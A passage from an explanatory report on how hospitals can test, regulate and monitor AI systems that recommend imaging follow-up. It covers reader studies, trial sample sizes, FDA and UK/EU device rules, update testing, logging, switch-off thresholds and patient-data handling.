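| Silent running | Only the evaluation team | Accuracy on new cases, speed, technical failures | Whether clinicians make better decisions |
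| Reader study | Clinicians, on past cases | Effect on accuracy and reading time | Effect on patients |
| Prospective trial | Clinicians, during care | Whether patients get better care | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

### Silent running

In silent running, or shadow mode, the system processes new images but the clinicians treating the patients can't see its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS chest X-ray service that did this with software that flags possible lung cancers. The evaluation team reviewed the outputs afterwards and used the results to choose settings and to prepare a safety case under DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing the clinical risks of health software.

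Researchers can compare a guideline system's recommendation with what the clinician ordered. Clinicians often depart from guidelines, so a mismatch isn't necessarily the system's error. An expert should therefore review the mismatches and a sample of the matches, since the clinician and the system can both be wrong. The hospital has to decide beforehand what happens if the system finds a cancer that the clinician missed. If the team anonymises the data, as the NHS team did, someone needs a secure way to trace the patient.

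*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that American ethics boards usually review silent studies faster, but must still determine whether the software is a medical device. It also calls for tests on patient subgroups and on difficult images, such as those with severe metal artefacts. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent studies can't directly show savings in reporting time, because nobody is using the output.

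### Reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians assess the same past cases with and without the system. The main design problem is that readers may do better the second time because they remember the case. *Astra* (2026) describes a good way to handle this. Radiologists drafted reports on 40 chest or 40 abdominal CT scans, half with AI drafts and half without, then swapped the halves two weeks later. Senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which ones involved AI.

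Other studies control for memory less well. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice in a balanced order, but without a set gap between readings. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), every participant read the same X-rays three times and used the AI-prefilled reports last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The AI alone still outperformed the readers who used it, which means they rejected some of its correct suggestions or added errors.

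Reader studies of AI-drafted reports have found large time savings. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites one in which drafts cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

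A good study of a guideline system would compare three conditions: the clinician's usual references, a guideline search from the clinician's own findings, and the full system with its image description. The difference between the last two would show whether the image description adds anything. A comparison with unaided clinicians alone would be too easy, because clinicians can already type their findings into a guideline search.

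### Prospective studies

The closest prospective studies also concern draft reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists independently reported each patient's X-ray, one with an AI draft and one without. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports before clinical use. The average quality score was 4.36 with the drafts and 4.12 without, a small but statistically significant gain. The main outcomes were report quality, agreement, preference and reading time, so the study doesn't establish whether patients benefited.

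*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* found that AI assistance cut the median time to produce a chest X-ray report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays, the median fell to 12 seconds, but times alone can't show whether this reflects efficient checking or hasty approval. In another prospective study of 18,680 X-rays, cited in the systematic review, AI saved time only on X-rays it classified as normal. Reading time for X-rays with findings stayed at about 18.5 seconds. A guideline system is mainly useful for abnormal images, so it may save less time than these averages suggest.

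AI-drafted reports can come close to radiologists' reports in quality and still contain many errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that findings were missing from 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. These percentages are based on repeated ratings rather than separate patients.

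No published trial appears to have tested a system that goes from image to guideline and measured what happened to patients. One reason may be the number of patients required. For two equal groups, a standard estimate of the number per group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates without and with the system. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The rates below are invented.

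| Outcome | Without | With | Patients per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient gets the recommended follow-up on time | 40% | 50% | About 385 |
| Cancer diagnosis is delayed | 1% | 0.5% | About 4,665 |

The trial should randomise clinics instead of patients, because clinicians who learn a rule from the system may apply it to patients in the comparison group. Randomising clinics requires more patients, since patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 40 patients per clinic and a ρ of 0.02, the groups grow to about 680 and 8,300.

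Timely follow-up is therefore the more practical main outcome. The trial should separately record whether the clinician ordered the right scan and whether the patient had it, because correct advice doesn't prevent missed appointments.

### Reporting standards

A reporting standard is a checklist of what researchers should disclose about a study. Four are relevant here, and one project may need several of them.

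| Standard | Type of study | Main details it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy, including tests on stored cases | Source and handling of the images, reference diagnosis, results for different patient groups |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or testing of a language model | Model version, prompts and settings, how people or software graded the output |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use in live care | How clinicians used the system, errors and harms, changes made during the study |
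| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trial | Software version, handling of poor or missing images, how the output affected decisions, analysis of errors |

*Beyond Time Saved* explains that DECIDE-AI suits systems that developers are still changing during clinical use. A study that follows a checklist is easier to judge but may still be poorly designed. Researchers who test a guideline retrieval system should also report the date of the knowledge base and the search settings, because a change to either can alter the advice.

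### When American device rules apply

In 2016, US law excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, interprets the exclusion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January, which replaced one issued on 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from the law, and software must meet all of them:

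1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals, such as those from a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

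A model that writes an image description fails the first condition. The FDA's examples of image analysis include determining the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. A phone photograph of a rash also counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. Showing the clinician the description and the guideline passage helps with the fourth condition but doesn't make up for failing the first.

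The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for some software that works from a radiologist's findings. In one of its examples, the software turns the findings into a proposed summary for the report, with a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, and a professional then has to review and finalise the summary. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings or measurements, the FDA regulates it as a device.

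| Version of the system | Likely position in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| A model describes the scan and software recommends follow-up | Device |
| A radiologist enters "single solid nodule, 7 mm" and software finds the guideline | No active device regulation, if it meets the other conditions |
| Authorised detection software reports the nodule and a separate program finds the guideline | The detection software is a device; the guideline program may fall outside the rules |
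| Any version that gives recommendations directly to patients | Device |

The third row is an inference from the fact that the FDA treats results from legally marketed detection software as medical information. The guideline program would have to use those results in the way the detection software's labelling allows. The FDA has a separate policy for products that combine device and non-device functions.

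The number of options the software gives also affects whether it meets the third condition. A list of options can meet it, such as the CT, PET/CT and tissue sample the software could list for a 9 mm nodule. A single specific output, such as a repeat CT for the 7 mm nodule, normally fails it, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* calls this a significant departure from the 2022 guidance and says such software can count as non-device. The FDA's wording is narrower, since it covers only enforcement.

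To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how they built and tested the software, and any missing or unexpected patient data. They should also identify their sources, such as guidelines, with dates or versions. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

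In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, says the change makes many uses of language models possible but warns that professionals may not catch a wrong recommendation. A version that starts from a radiologist's findings can still retrieve an outdated guideline or the wrong table row. Without FDA review, the developer and the hospital have to find those errors themselves.

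### AI-drafted reports at the FDA

Software that drafts a report directly from an image is the closest commercial product to the image description step. In June 2026, Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the FDA had authorised none of these tools. It appears to have authorised none by early December either. Companies can't sell the tools in the United States without authorisation, but some radiology practices use them in research studies with ethics approval.

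Three such products have Breakthrough Device Designation. Cognita Chest X-Ray was the first to receive it, in March. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% improvement in reading efficiency in preliminary data.

Aidoc announced on 25 June that First Read had received a breakthrough designation. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool meant to draft reports on more than 100 findings, but the designation covers only four life-threatening ones (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

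Harrison.ai followed in November with software that also uses earlier images and the patient's history. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that the software's drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. The announcement doesn't give the number of false findings in the drafts or how many of the missed abnormalities radiologists would have accepted.

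Breakthrough designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, priority review and, where appropriate, more flexible trial designs. It doesn't mean the FDA has found the product safe or effective. Palmer puts the number of designated products at nearly 1,300, and Harrison.ai says only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the rest may still receive it.

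The FDA has cleared related products with narrower functions. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared software in September that detects and locates suspected abnormalities. The software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but the clearance doesn't cover drafting reports. HOPPR sells a tool that drafts reports from the findings of separate AI models that the radiology practice chooses, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

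Draft reports are hard to validate because they can contain thousands of different findings, each with a location, a severity and changes over time. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every finding would be infeasible. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten models that draft reports, found them generally weak at measuring and locating findings. A guideline system depends on those measurements and locations, and its developer would also have to validate the follow-up advice.

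### European and British rules

HealthManagement's *Post market surveillance for AI in medical imaging* explains that AI imaging software in the European Union falls under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The device regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software that starts from a radiologist's findings. Software that provides information for diagnosing or treating a particular patient is normally a device of class IIa or higher, which an independent body must assess before sale. The full system and the version with typed findings would therefore probably both need assessment, but a plain keyword search of guidelines that gives no advice about a particular patient probably would not.

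The AI Act classes AI in devices that need a third-party conformity assessment as high-risk. The resulting duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight don't apply to medical devices until after 2026. *AI medical device post market surveillance regulations*, a consensus statement from the European Society of Radiology, warns that EU law lacks guidance specific to imaging. It also notes that radiologists share responsibility for monitoring devices after sale.

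Great Britain has its own device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Since October 2024, a separate regulation has required healthcare providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, lists the required entries, which include the current version and the year it was installed. The college suggests adding AI devices for other types of image to the inventory.

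The college has also updated its guidance on fitting AI into radiologists' work. Latest Health News (2026) reports that the second edition came out in October 2026 and replaces the 2021 edition. The consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows* has several standards that matter for a guideline system:

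- Hospitals should use an algorithm only for its intended purpose.
- Suppliers should declare its accuracy, including sensitivity and specificity for each abnormality.
- The AI analysis should be ready before the radiologist starts reading.
- Radiologists should check reports written by language models, and they keep legal responsibility for interpreting the image.

Even when the analysis is ready in advance, the radiologist can look at the images first. The draft recommends hiding AI marks from trainees until they have formed their own view, and the evidence on over-reliance suggests that experienced clinicians could benefit from this too. In a separate draft on reporting standards, the Royal College of Radiologists asks that reports make clear which content came from AI.

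Britain's arrangements for reporting errors and assigning blame are still incomplete. In a position statement on regulation, the Royal College of Radiologists calls for a single national monitoring system and a national discussion of who is liable when clinicians have used AI.

### Changes, logs and switching off

A system that passed its tests can get worse after an update, as MedGemma did on one set of questions about medical images. The hospital should keep the original test set and repeat the relevant parts after each change.

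| Change | Tests to repeat before use |
| --- | --- |
| Vision-language model, its prompt or a scanner | Descriptions for each affected type of image |
| Embedding model, search index or ranking settings | Search for the gold passages; cases that call for abstention |
| Guideline | Passages against the original pages; cases where the advice should change and cases where it shouldn't |
| Language model or its instructions | Recommendations from correct descriptions and gold passages |

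After each of these changes, the hospital should also run the whole system on a smaller set of cases. Its contract should lock the model version, because a supplier that updates an online model without notice leaves the hospital no time to test it. Keeping the previous version lets staff switch back quickly. In the United States, the FDA can approve a plan for specified future changes to a device, so the company doesn't need a new application for each one.

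Logs make it possible to trace an error to its source. For each case, the system should record:

- the image's identifier and the original description, with any corrections by the clinician;
- the query and the retrieved passages, with their guideline versions;
- the versions of the models and the search index;
- the recommendation, the clinician's decision and any reason for rejecting the advice.

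Suppose a patient's 9 mm nodule got the advice for a 7 mm one. A reviewer could use the log to find out whether the model measured it wrongly, the clinician changed the size or the search returned the wrong row. Corrections can also give early warning of a problem. If clinicians start correcting the size field more often after a scanner upgrade, the measurements may have become less accurate. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the measurements have improved or that clinicians have stopped checking them.

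Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists divides monitoring into people, process and product. For a guideline system, that means checking whether clinicians confirm the description, whether every eligible image is processed, and whether the findings and advice are correct. The college recommends regular audits against pathology results or patient outcomes where possible, and otherwise against radiologists' reports or follow-up scans. The guidance does not cover language model tools, but the same checks suit them. Staff should report incidents to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, including near misses and events that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

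The hospital should decide in advance when to switch off the system. One confirmed error that could have caused serious harm should be enough to suspend the affected function while staff investigate. For less serious errors, a limit can separate a real deterioration from chance. For example, if experts audit 50 random cases a month and the accepted error rate is 5%, the hospital might suspend the system at seven or more errors.

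| True error rate | Chance of seven or more errors in a month |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% |
| 15% | 64% |

This limit rarely causes a false alarm, but it would miss a tripling of the error rate in about a third of months. Two monthly audits would catch it about 87% of the time. A larger sample would detect it sooner but would take more expert time. Staff also need a working alternative, such as an ordinary guideline search, so that switching the system off doesn't delay care.

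### Patient data

Clinicians may put patient data into a tool that the hospital hasn't approved. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that Monument Health, an American healthcare organisation, blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that a doctor had entered information from more than 100 patient records. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from medical literature. Blocking the service protects the data but removes a tool that clinicians want, so a hospital should offer an approved alternative.

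An image-based system handles more sensitive data than a typed guideline search. DICOM files store the patient's identity, and some images also have a name written into the picture itself. If the hospital runs the vision-language model on its own computers, the search needs only the findings and a few details, such as age and cancer history. A rare combination of these could still identify the patient.

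The logs are patient records too. The hospital should restrict who can read them, set a date for deleting them, and prohibit the supplier from using them for training without a lawful basis. It should keep them long enough to investigate a delayed cancer diagnosis, which may come to light years after the original scan.
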